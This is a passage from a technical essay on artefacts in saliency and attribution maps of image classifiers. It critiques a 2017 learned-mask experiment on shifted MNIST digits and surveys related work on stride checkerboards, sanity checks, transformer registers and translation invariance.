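A stride doesn't automatically favour some pixels over others. If the pixels in one row of the image are numbered from 0, the first layer's filters, which are 4 pixels wide, start at pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on. Pixels 8 and 9 both lie under the filters that start at 6 and 8, and pixels 10 and 11 lie under those that start at 8 and 10. Away from the edges, each pixel lies under exactly two filter positions in its row and four in the full image.

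The second layer has the same filter width and stride, so each first-layer unit again feeds two second-layer positions per row. The table counts the routes from a pixel through the first layer to the second in a network without padding.

| Pixel in the row | First-layer positions | Routes to the second layer | Second-layer positions reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
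| 11 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The number of routes is the same for every interior pixel. The last column repeats every 4 pixels only because the four routes from pixels 8 and 9 spread over three positions, while those from pixels 10 and 11 lead to two. If all the weights were equal, every interior pixel would affect the output equally, so the geometry alone does not produce a grid.

The learned weights could produce a grid. Each row of a first-layer filter has four weights, a, b, c and d. The filter moves in steps of 2, so it multiplies even-numbered pixels only by a and c, and odd-numbered pixels only by b and d. If a and c are larger than b and d across most of the ten filters, the classifier is more sensitive to even-numbered pixels, and the image has a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels. An imbalance in the second layer can add a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels.

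It's plausible that training leaves such imbalances in place. Neighbouring pixels in a shrunken digit tend to have similar brightness, so the classifier's accuracy depends mostly on the sum of two neighbouring weights and very little on how the sum is divided between them. Differences in the random starting weights could then persist to the end of training. (Gradient maps can show checkerboard patterns with a related cause.)

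The mask would exaggerate even a moderate imbalance. In the one-pixel example, a blank pixel at the centre with weight 0.5 has an importance of 0.87. A neighbour with weight 0.2 would have an importance of 0.20, and one with weight 0.17 would have an importance of zero. So a smooth variation in sensitivity can appear in the map as isolated bright pixels on a dark background.

The classifier is the only part of the experiment with a built-in spacing of this kind. The digits can start at any pixel, so neither the inputs nor the noise favour every second or fourth column. The mask network is fully connected and has no information about which pixels are neighbours. It would train just as well with all 784 pixels shuffled into a fixed random order. If measurements showed that the grid repeats exactly, the classifier's stride would be the obvious source.

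Regular spacing can arise without a built-in period. Keeping one blank pixel puts a hole in an inserted stroke, which makes keeping an adjacent pixel less useful, so the protected pixels might spread out. A grid that formed this way would probably appear in a different place each time the mask network was trained, whereas a grid caused by the stride would stay in the same place as long as the classifier did not change.

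The paper's other image experiments are weak evidence against the idea that stride alone is enough to produce the grid. The classifier for small colour photographs starts with filters 5 pixels wide at stride 2. These cover pixels unevenly, because the pixels along a row alternate between lying under three filter positions and two. If stride were enough, this classifier's maps should show a stronger grid than the digit maps, but Grimm and colleagues don't mention one. The evidence is weak because the detail in a photograph's mask could easily hide a fine pattern.

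The grid is weaker near the edges, but this doesn't help to separate these explanations because three effects all make the edges less important. Without padding, the first pixel in a row has only one route to the second layer, and the number of routes rises to four by the seventh pixel. The noise also adds ink near the edges less often, and the classifier trains on fewer digits there.

### One background for every digit

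Each output of the mask network has its own bias, a constant that does not depend on the input. The easiest way to produce a reasonable mask for every image is to store one background pattern in the biases and use the hidden units to add a patch around the digit. A grid stored in the biases would be identical in every map, even if the best background differed from image to image.

The best background probably differs between images. For example, a classifier choosing between two digits might favor the right one by 10 points in one image and by 2 in another. If inserted ink reduces both leads by 2 points, the penalty L rises by about 0.0002 for the first image and by 0.33 for the second. Replacing one pixel completely adds 5/784, or 0.0064, to the reward. It is therefore not worth keeping even one pixel blank to prevent the change in the first image, but it is worth keeping about 50 blank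 in the second.

So masks optimised for individual images should have stronger backgrounds for ambiguous digits than for clear ones. A grid of constant strength would suggest that the mask network learned a compromise, unless the classifier classifies nearly all digits with similar confidence. Under the other explanations, the grid's positions should stay the same because the classifier's weights don't change between inputs, but its strength could vary.

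The masks for photographs also share features within a class, such as tail feathers for birds and hulls for ships. Grimm and colleagues take these shared features as signs that the classifier has learned a standard representation of each class. But the mask network could also have learned a template for each class, which would explain why its masks vary so little between inputs.

In their experiment with the video game Pong, the mask does not appear to change at all. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It trained on 64-by-64-pixel frames, with other frames as noise. The mask highlights the columns where the paddles move and the area where the ball usually is, which are also the parts of the screen that differ between frames. A pixel with the same value in every frame cannot appear important, for the same reason that the digit maps have an empty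 corner.

Grimm and colleagues inferred that the autoencoder stores the pixel values of whole columns rather than tracking the paddles. They tested this by adding a second copy of the player's paddle. The autoencoder reproduced both paddles when they were in the same column, although it had never seen two in one column. When the copy was elsewhere on the screen, the autoencoder failed to reproduce it and often drew a ball in its place. This evidence supports their reading of the map without relying on the mask network, so a mask that stays constant can reflect something real about the network under study.

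Masks optimised for one digit image at a time would show whether the mask network is responsible for the grid's constancy, but Grimm and colleagues report none. If these masks had no grid in the background, the mask network would be the source of the grid. If they had a grid in the same place but of varying strength, the mask network would have contributed only the uniform strength. Training the mask network with zeros as noise would be another check, because the best mask would then have an empty background. Any background that remained would have to come from the mask network's compromises, as did the high ranking of absent words in its mask for the Apple post.

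### What the grid could still reveal about the classifier

A defender of the detection account can accept most of this. The noise may be why blank pixels need protection, but the mask doesn't protect them all equally. It protects those where added ink would hurt classification most. On this view, the grid shows where the classifier is most sensitive to the noise.

The noise statistics support this reply. Each of the 36 pixels in the central 6 by 6 block is equally likely to receive ink from a noise image, so differences in ink frequency cannot make one brighter than its neighbour. If the grid is visible there and reappears in the same place when the mask network is retrained from a new random start, its most likely source is uneven sensitivity in the classifier. Grimm and colleagues would then be right that the grid reveals something about how the classifier works.

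But the classifier can be sensitive to ink at a pixel without using that pixel to detect whether a digit is present. The penalty L compares probabilities for the ten digit classes, and the classifier has no output for the presence of a digit. A blank pixel is protected when ink there would shift probability from one class to another. This could happen because the pixel feeds a general digit detector, as the two-phase reading requires, but it could equally happen because ink there counts directly as evidence for a 4 and against a 7. A stride-related imbalance in the filter weights would make the same pixels stand out in either case. Even measuring the spacing precisely might not show which explanation is right, since gaps of 2 or 4 pixels are also smaller than a digit.

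## Artefacts in other kinds of map

Regular grids also appear in maps made without masks or replacement noise. Researchers have studied several kinds of artefact in such maps using controls that the 2017 experiment lacks, such as untrained networks, repeated training runs and layers swapped one at a time.

### Checkerboards in gradients

Gradient maps of convolutional networks often contain a fine checkerboard pattern. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced it to the spacing of the filters, starting with networks that generate images. Such a network enlarges a small array by having each of its points contribute to a square of pixels in a larger array. If the width of the squares isn't a multiple of the distance between their centres, they overlap unevenly. With squares 3 pixels wide and centres 2 pixels apart, some pixels in a row receive twice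 as many contributions as others, and in two dimensions some receive four times as many.

Computing the gradient of a convolutional layer involves the same operation, because each unit passes its derivative back to every pixel in its receptive field. When these fields overlap unevenly, some pixels receive more contributions than their neighbours, whatever the image contains.

To test the explanation, Odena and colleagues swapped layers in an image generator. When the last two layers used the painting operation, the images had artefacts at spacings of 2 and 4 pixels. When only the last layer used it, the 4-pixel pattern disappeared. Replacing it everywhere with plain enlargement followed by an ordinary convolution removed both patterns, which had been present even before training. The researchers also varied the discriminator, the network that scores the generator's images during training.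 The generated images had strong artefacts when the discriminator's first layer had stride 2, and very mild ones when it had no stride. The discriminator affects the generator only through gradients, so the artefacts must have come from the gradients.

The 2017 classifier's filters are 4 pixels wide and move in steps of 2, so they overlap evenly. Odena and colleagues found that networks with even overlap still often learn weights that cause similar but milder artefacts, and their example is a generator with the same filter width and stride. This makes it more plausible that the stride caused the 2017 background grid, although a generator is a different kind of network.

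In the map of a translated digit, the checkerboard should be most regular in the blank background. All the units of one first-layer filter have the same value there, so their rectifiers are all in the same state. Only the position-dependent weights of the readout disturb the repetition. If the filters weight even-numbered pixels 1.5 times as heavily as odd-numbered ones along both rows and columns, the brightest background pixels are 2.25 times as bright as the dimmest. When the digit moves by one pixel, the grid stays in place, so a stroke that was on bright pixels is now on dim ones.

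Pooling can produce a similar pattern. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the gradient goes back to that value's position and the other positions get zero. Average pooling shares the gradient equally across the block. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of ResNet50, a widely used photo classifier. The amount jumped at every max-pooling layer in both trained and untrained copies, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly changed the result. The 2017 classifier has no pooling layers, so of these two causes, only stride applies to it.

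Their repair, FORGrad, removes all detail finer than a cut-off from the gradient. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and mapping method, to maximise a score called faithfulness. The score compares how quickly the predicted probability rises when the highest-rated pixels are added to an empty image with how it changes when they are removed from the full one. On 1,280 photographs not used for choosing the cut-off, the faithfulness of plain gradient maps rose from 0.18 to 0.28. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, improved from 0.23 to 0.37. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, fell from 0.36 to 0.35. The best method, RISE, which covers random parts of the image, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds per 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for the filtered gradient.

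To test whether the removed detail is noise, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how the output changes when the input changes slightly. The filtered gradient predicted this almost as well as the full one, and much better than a shuffled gradient. So the fine detail matters little for the perturbations they tried, but it may matter more for other changes to an image.

Filtering would also damage maps of small digits. To remove a grid with 4-pixel spacing from the map of a 28-pixel image, a filter must remove everything at that scale or finer. The strokes of a 12-pixel digit are only a pixel or two wide, so the filtered map would keep the patch around the digit but lose most of the strokes inside it.

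Shifting the image is a gentler way to reduce the artefacts. When Odena and colleagues optimised images using a network's gradients, they reduced the artefacts by applying the network at a different offset in each step. For a digit map, the equivalent would be to shift the image by 0 to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, compute a gradient map for each of the 16 versions, shift the maps back and average them. Averaging would largely cancel a grid tied to the layers. Someone who wants to know how this classifier works may prefer to keep the grid, though. The gradient is an exact derivative, so if it is larger at even-numbered pixels, the classifier really is more sensitive there. It would be a mistake, however, to interpret the pattern as something the classifier learned about digits.

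### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can reach similar accuracy and still give different maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on ten classes of photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random choices made during training. All had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For one photograph of a golf ball, the maps from two copies highlighted areas that barely overlapped.

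To measure the variation, they computed the average and standard deviation of each pixel's importance across the copies. The signal-to-noise ratio is the overall size of the averages divided by the overall size of the standard deviations. When the ratio is below 1, the differences between copies are larger than what the copies have in common.

| Kind of map | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
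| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SHAP estimates a pixel's average contribution across many combinations of the other inputs. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of one layer, weighted by their average gradients. Grad-CAM was the only method to exceed 1, but its maps are coarse, so they contain less detail that could differ.

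Much, but not all, of the variation comes from the starting weights. In a separate comparison, giving every copy the same starting weights raised the ratio for gradients from 0.69 to only 0.83. Woerl and colleagues also trained small networks of various shapes on pictures of clothing. The ratio rose with more filters per layer, fell with more layers, and fell sharply when they added rectifiers or max-pooling. The 2017 classifier's few layers should raise its ratio, but its few filters and its rectifiers should lower it.

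The fix is to average the maps of several independently trained networks. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 would raise it about 5.5-fold, from 0.59 to about 3.2 for ResNet18's gradient maps. Thirty copies of a classifier as small as the 2017 one would take little time to train.

Woerl and colleagues treat the variation as noise because they are thinking of researchers who use a classifier to study the data, for instance to learn which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour responds to treatment. For someone studying one particular classifier, the variation may reflect real differences, since two networks can rely on different pixels. An average over 30 networks describes what such networks tend to share, but it may not describe exactly how any one of them works.

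When attention maps from many networks trained on translated digits are averaged, the patch around the digit should remain, because every accurate network depends on the digit, but a checkerboard in the background might disappear. If random starting weights decide whether a network favours even or odd pixels in each direction, a 2-pixel grid has four possible versions, and averaging would blend them into a uniform grey. A grid that remained would have a cause common to all the networks, such as how their layers line up with the edge of the image.

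There is much less evidence about learned masks. Woerl and colleagues left masking methods to later work, though their first trial of one method that optimises changes to the image suggested less variation. A mask network would also start from its own random weights, so an experimenter would have to retrain it with the classifier fixed before attributing a difference between two masks to the classifier.

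### Maps that hardly depend on the weights

A map can also change too little when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from last to first, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. They ran this test on a large photograph classifier and on small networks trained on MNIST or on pictures of clothing.

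Randomising the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each rectifier, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods to an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looks much like a guided backpropagation map.

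"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" partly explains why a gradient map can show edges even if the network's weights are random. It uses a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a rectifier and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it.

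For methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness, randomisation scrambled the signs of the importance values, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps still looked similar, though, and scored as similar on measures that ignore the sign. The similarity was particularly strong on MNIST, where the product is zero across the black background, so any set of gradients produces a picture of the digit.

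A second test uses a network trained on shuffled labels. The network can only memorise them, so its accuracy is over 95% on its training images but at chance level on new ones. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. An analyst who saw only that map could easily conclude that the network had learned what a 0 looks like.

However, digits are a doubtful choice for these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only the digit. A random network's output also depends on the digit, so the correct maps for random and trained networks may both show it. Similar maps would then be little evidence about the method.

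They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, half of the MNIST images were missing their lower half, and the network had to tell whether an image was complete. In another, a digit shared the image with a rectangle, a circle or nothing. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object that mattered for the task and looked different from the maps of a random network. They got a similar result with pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. The evidence is limited to example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

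Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to how the test is scored. The score is often SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in structure. The test rewards dissimilarity, so two unrelated maps of pure noise get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which could partly explain why they do so well.

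Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should survive some randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Areas with strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size. By their formula, the chance that the weaker group contributes more under random weights is at most about 6%. In a network with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly affect the output.

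The randomisation test also ranks methods differently from a test on the trained network. Binder and colleagues replaced the regions each map rated highest in 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, though it had ranked below it in the randomisation test. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a method's maps respond to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods whose maps do.

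Later work mostly keeps the test and changes the scoring. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two versions. One averages maps over several slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise. The other drops the similarity score and measures how much more complex the maps become when all the weights are random. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites the objection by Binder and colleagues and replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of local edges. Sarpong and Commey include a randomisation check in their reporting checklist and advise against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that is largely insensitive to the weights.

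*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) tries to repair the maps. It computes gradients for all the classes, compares them at each pixel, and removes pixels that lose their relevance in the comparison. With this change, gradient times brightness passes the sanity checks.

The problem that Yona and Greenfeld describe is extreme for translated digits. Even an untrained convolutional network responds most strongly where the ink is, so a map will probably show a patch around the digit whether or not the network has been trained. The cluttered version of Translated MNIST, which has pieces of other digits in the background, would be a better test. A trained network should depend mostly on the whole digit, while an untrained one should also depend on the clutter.

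A learned mask can pass the test trivially if an untrained classifier gives all ten digits roughly equal probability for any image. Replacing pixels then hardly changes the output, so the best mask replaces everything, and the resulting empty map differs from the original. In *Playing the network backward*, two methods similarly produced constant maps because the randomised network's output no longer depended on the image regions. The paper gives such maps a similarity of zero by convention. For the 2017 method, a more useful control would keep the trained filters and randomise only the readout, with weights large enough to produce confident answers.

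### Bright background patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers, like convolutional networks, can produce maps with misleading backgrounds. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that some patches of plain background stand out in these maps. The tokens for these patches have an unusually high norm (the length of the token when treated as a vector). They propose that the network reuses tokens with little information of their own as storage for computations about the whole image.

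A token with large values can receive a large share of the attention, because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. If a 28 by 28 pixel image is cut into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and all the scores are equal, each patch gets about 2% of the attention. If one patch's score is 3 higher than the others, its weight is e³ (about 20) times that of each other patch, so it gets nearly 30% of the attention and the others get about 1.5% each. On a map, that patch is a bright square and the digit is barely visible.

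The map correctly shows that the network gathers information from the bright patch, but that information concerns the whole image. Readers misread the map if they assume that a token still describes only the patch it came from.

Darcet and colleagues repair this by adding extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and can hold such information. They report that networks trained with registers have smooth attention maps and no large background tokens, whether or not the training used labels. However, the network must be retrained, so the clean map belongs to a different network from the one with the artefact.

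*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) imitates the effect of registers without retraining. It identifies the individual neurons that create the large tokens and edits their activations while the network runs. Identifying these neurons also supports the explanation, because it locates the source of the large tokens inside the network. But the editing changes the network's computation, so the cleaned map describes the original network only if the output stays the same.

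*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares different designs to examine whether every vision transformer needs such a repair. It counts a token as an outlier if its norm is in the top 2% for that model, which would be a single patch in the 49-patch digit image. Every model has outliers by this rule, so their number can't show whether a model has the problem. The paper therefore checks whether outliers behave differently from the other tokens by comparing how similar tokens are within each group.

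This artefact can appear in many places in a transformer's map of a shifted digit, because most of the patches are blank. The blank patches are identical, so their tokens start out differing only in their position embeddings, which are numbers added to each token to encode where its patch was. If one blank patch becomes bright and its neighbour doesn't, the difference must come from position, either absolute or relative to the digit.

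Position embeddings can also cause a more regular pattern of artefacts in a transformer's feature maps. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that the artefacts remained when the network received only position embeddings, with no image content, and were absent in a network trained without position embeddings. To remove them, the paper splits a feature map into a part that depends on image content and a part that depends on position, then discards the positional part. It separates the two by requiring an object to have the same features in different crops of the image.

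Both explanations can be true, since a network can store information in a few background patches and also have a faint positional pattern over the whole image. Registers address the storage in background patches, and the split into two parts is aimed at the positional pattern.

*ElasticDino* (2026) warns that if the positional part is removed entirely, the features no longer support judgements about where things are relative to each other. Without any position information, a transformer treats the patches as an unordered set, so swapping the patches in the top half of a 6 with those in the bottom half would not change its prediction. The network therefore needs position information to recognise a shape spread over several patches, even though the positional pattern may look like noise in a map.

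The control with position embeddings alone is easy to adapt to other networks. Drawing a digit classifier's usual map for a blank image shows which background features appear without a digit.

### Moving the digit

A further test is to shift the digit and see which parts of the map move with it. If a classifier's score is exactly invariant to shifts, the gradient map must move with the digit. This is because brightening a pixel next to the digit and brightening the corresponding pixel next to its shifted copy produce images that are shifted copies of each other, so the score changes by the same amount in both cases. Any part of the map that stays in place needs another explanation.

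*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) scores mapping methods on whether their maps shift with the image, a property called equivariance, and finds that several methods fail even on networks that are invariant by design. Methods that compare the image with a baseline, such as an image that stands for the absence of information, are sure to be equivariant only if the shift leaves the baseline unchanged, as it does with an all-black image but not with a fixed photograph.

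The noise in the 2017 masks doesn't meet this condition either, because it has far more ink in the middle than at the edges. Even with a perfectly invariant classifier, the background of a learned mask would therefore not move with the digit. Shifting the noise images at random, with wrap-around at the edges, would remove this cause, although some images would then contain digits cut in two.

For the 2017 classifier, the test needs shifts smaller than 4 pixels as well as multiples of 4, as the table shows. The second-layer features shift exactly with the digit only when it moves by a multiple of 4 pixels. But a grid that repeats every 2 or 4 pixels looks the same after such a move, so a test that used only these moves would miss it.

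| Feature of the map | Digit moves 4 pixels | Digit moves 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Patch around the digit | Moves 4 pixels | Moves 1 pixel |
| Grid that repeats every 4 pixels and is fixed to the image | Stays, but looks as if it could have moved | Visibly stays |
| Single bright spot fixed in the background | Visibly stays | Visibly stays |
| Outline from an edge detector | Moves 4 pixels | Moves 1 pixel |

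With maps for all 289 placements of the digit, an experimenter can separate the fixed background from the part that follows the digit. Averaging each pixel over only the placements in which the digit's box doesn't cover it gives the background. Shifting all the maps so that the digits coincide, and then averaging, gives the part that follows the digit. The background average uses 288 placements for a corner pixel but only 145 for a pixel in the middle.

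The edge detector passes the shift test perfectly, even though its map contains no information about the network. Gradient times brightness has a similar advantage, because it is always zero on a black background. The shift test therefore works best alongside the randomisation test.

A feature can also fail the test without being an artefact, because the network may itself treat positions differently. The 2017 readout has separate weights for every position, transformers have position embeddings, and padding affects a network's responses near the edges of an image. An accurate map of such a network should have some features that stay in place when the digit moves. The experimenter can start by checking whether the class probabilities change when the digit moves. If they do, the classifier isn't invariant, and an accurate map need not move exactly with the digit. Even if they don't, the network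 could reach the same answer through different units at each position.

A direct check is to add a dot of ink at a bright point in the fixed pattern, then at a dark point nearby, and compare how much the class scores change. A consistent difference over many digits would mean that the pattern reflects the classifier's behaviour, whatever caused the pattern.

### Finding a planted flaw

People mostly use maps to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't, but a map can pass all these tests without helping with that. Standard benchmarks measure this usefulness only indirectly. In the comparison by Muzellec and colleagues, filtering the gradient clearly improved the faithfulness score but hardly affected μFidelity, another common score, which checks whether importance values predict the effect of removing random sets of pixels. They found that random maps with more fine detail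 get a higher μFidelity. They also suggest that methods which cover parts of the image may do well on faithfulness because that score is computed by removing and adding pixels.

Planting a flaw gives a clearer answer, because the experimenter knows what the map should show. Yona and Greenfeld came close to this when they trained networks to name a shape and ignore the digit beside it. Both methods they tried highlighted the right object, but the images were simple and the experimenters knew where to look.

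Casper and colleagues set a harder task in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 hidden triggers in a photograph classifier, such as a small patch that makes it give a wrong label chosen in advance. They then ran 16 map-drawing methods on images that contained a trigger. The methods often failed to pick out the trigger, even with these images, which someone searching for an unknown flaw would not have.

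A similar experiment with translated digits would be easy to run. The experimenter could put a small mark in one corner of every training image except the 7s, so that a blank corner identifies a 7. On an image of a 7, a learned mask with zeros as noise could never reveal that the classifier relies on the blank corner, because it would replace a blank corner with a blank corner. With training images as noise, the mark would usually appear in the corner and could change the classifier's answer, so a good mask would have to show the blank corner as important.

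## Why accuracy depends on where the digit is

Grimm and colleagues also tested their interpretation of the maps by measuring accuracy. If a classifier detects digits at a fixed grid of points, it should misread more digits in regions the grid doesn't cover. Accuracy did fall where the grid was weak or missing. But a classifier can also be less accurate in one part of an image because it trained on fewer digits there.

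### The two accuracy tests

For the first test, Grimm and colleagues shrank digits to 7 by 7 pixels and centred them at every pixel where they fit. Their colour map of the classifier's accuracy at each position shows that accuracy fell near the edges of the image, where the grid is faintest. For the second test, they used the classifier trained without digits in the bottom-right corner, where the grid is also absent. Its accuracy fell when they placed digits in that corner.

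Both results appear only as colour images, without numerical values. The paper doesn't explain how the accuracies were normalised, so a cooler colour could mean a drop of two percentage points or of fifty. We also can't tell from accuracy alone whether the classifier failed to detect the digit or responded strongly to it but gave it the wrong class.

The detection account's most specific prediction is that a small digit between two detection points inside the grid should be harder to classify than the same digit on top of one. Grimm and colleagues comment only on the edges and the corner, which differ from the middle of the image in other ways besides the grid.

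### Small digits are a new kind of input

The classifier trained only on 12 by 12 digits, not on 7 by 7 digits. The ink of a 7 by 7 digit is about 5 pixels tall, compared with 8 or 9 in training, and most of its strokes look grey because they are less than a pixel wide. The whole digit can also fit inside one second-layer receptive field of 10 by 10 pixels, while a 12-pixel box cannot. The readout therefore receives combinations of features that it rarely or never received in training.

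A classifier that has learned to ignore the position of large digits may not ignore the position of small ones. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns similar to those in the training set. They argue that training on shifted copies gives convolutional networks only partial invariance. This could explain why accuracy fell especially sharply near the edges for smaller digits, though Grimm and colleagues, who report the effect, attribute it to small digits being harder to detect with a fixed grid.

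Small digits can also be centred where no training digit was. The centre of a 12-pixel box is always at least 6 pixels from the edge of the image, while the centre of a 7-pixel box can be 3.5 pixels from it. The small box has 22 × 22 = 484 possible positions, and in 228 of them (47%) its centre is closer to an edge than the centre of any training digit. So nearly half of the first accuracy map gives accuracy for digits whose size and position were both absent from training.

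### Few training digits near the edges

As calculated earlier, a pixel in the middle of the image falls inside the digit's box in about half of the training placements, while a corner pixel does in only 0.3%. This difference can weaken the grid near the edges, because the noise seldom adds ink there. It also means the classifier trains on fewer strokes near the edges, which can lower its accuracy there. The grid and the accuracy could therefore both decline toward the edges even if neither affects the other.

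The imbalance is smaller for the readout weights than for single pixels. Without padding, the digit's box overlaps the field of the top-left second-layer position in 100 of the 289 placements, or 35%, and the field of the central position in all of them. Each placement is equally likely, so the classifier trained on full-size digits in the corner as often as on digits in the centre. However, the corner has fewer similar examples nearby. Only 9 placements are within 2 pixels in each direction of a corner placement, counting itself, compared with 25 for a central one. Exposure could therefore cause a small drop for 12-pixel digits and a larger one for 7-pixel digits, but without figures nobody can compare this with the drop in 2017.

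Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect of training on shifted digits. He placed MNIST digits in a 40 by 40 frame and shifted them by up to 10 pixels in every direction, giving 441 versions of each. For each version, he measured the distance between the network's output and its output for the centred digit, then divided by the typical distance between outputs for different classes. A value of 0 means the shift did not change the output, and 1 means it changed the output as much as swapping the digit for one of another class typically does.

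In one experiment, five network designs were each trained twice, once on 50,000 centred digits and once on four shifted copies each of 12,500 digits. The two training sets were the same size, so any difference came from the shifts, not the amount of data. Every network trained on shifted digits was less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred ones, even though the designs had different numbers of convolutional and pooling layers. Depth and filter size had smaller effects. All the networks reached 98% to 99% accuracy on their test images, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a network handles shifts. The sensitivity results are given only as plots, without numerical values. The experiment also tested only the effect of including shifts in training, and did not compare frequent positions with rare ones.

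In *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021) used the same 441 shifts to find out which layers make the output stable. They measured stability with cosine similarity instead of distance. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Their networks had three convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and then a fully connected layer of 500 units before the output. On both MNIST and a set of small colour photographs, the similarity between shifted and unshifted images was much higher at the output than after the last convolutional layer. They concluded that the fully connected layers provide most of the invariance.

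Myburgh and colleagues warn that cosine similarity tends to be lower for longer lists, and this comparison uses 750 values after the last convolutional stage but only 10 at the output. A feature map that shifts perfectly with the digit would also score low, even though that is how a convolution should behave. Still, the result fits the 2017 classifier, in which only the readout can combine the different patterns that one digit produces at different positions. If the readout has to learn each position largely from examples, accuracy should depend on how many examples each position had.

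### A region without training digits

The held-out corner is an extreme case of low exposure. One second-layer position has its whole receptive field inside the corner without padding, and four do with one pixel of padding. During training, the readout weights for these positions multiplied only the constant values that a blank area produces, so training could not fit them to strokes. When a digit appears there, those weights add nearly random amounts to the ten class scores. A small digit makes this worse. A 7-pixel box has 36 possible placements wholly inside the corner, and without padding, the untrained position has the only receptive field that contains the entire box in 16 of them.

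So this classifier's accuracy should fall in the corner with or without detection points. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, found similar failures in much larger networks. They placed 50 by 50 pixel items, including MNIST digits, at the left of a black 224 by 224 canvas and trained seven convolutional networks to classify them there. They then tested the networks on the same items across the whole canvas. All the networks reached at least 95% accuracy at the training position. Elsewhere, those that started from random weights mostly did far worse, and two common designs, AlexNet and VGG16, were at chance. Only DenseNet-121 was consistently accurate on most of the datasets.

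Training on shifted images largely removed this dependence on position. A VGG16 network trained first on handwritten letters all over the canvas, and then on digits at a single position, classified digits across the whole canvas with 96.8% accuracy. The network had evidently learned something about shifts that carried over from letters to digits. Further training can weaken this ability. In one comparison, networks that had learned to classify 3D objects anywhere dropped to 79.56% accuracy after more training on the same objects at one position. Biscione and Bowers suggest that the networks had learned to ignore areas where no objects appeared in the second round of training.

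Biscione and Bowers's closest match to the held-out corner is a VGG16 network trained on letters everywhere except the upper-right quadrant. The network only partly recognised letters in that quadrant. It recognised E and Z perfectly across the whole canvas, but other letters much less well. A class-blind detector with no detection points in the quadrant should miss all letters there, or at least miss letters of similar size and thickness about equally often. The variation is easier to explain if what the network learned about position differs between letters, though they don't know what causes it.

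In another version, a network trained on the letters T to Z only in the upper-right quadrant, and on A to S only elsewhere, failed to recognise A to S in the upper-right quadrant. It still classified T to Z there, so a network can respond to ink in a region even where its accuracy is low.

In this version, however, position was itself a clue to the class. A shape in the upper right was always one of the last seven letters, so the network could learn to rule out the others there. The 2017 experiment provided no such clue, because it kept all ten digits out of the corner. The results with letters therefore don't explain why the 2017 classifier failed, but they do show that poor accuracy doesn't imply missing detection points.

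Biscione and Bowers also divided the canvas into nine areas and trained a network on a different pair of letters in each. The network recognised each letter only in the area where it had appeared during training, even though the letters together covered the whole canvas. Exposure therefore has to be counted separately for each combination of class and position. The 2017 training set is balanced in this respect if the random placement didn't depend on the digit.

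### Accuracy that repeats with the stride

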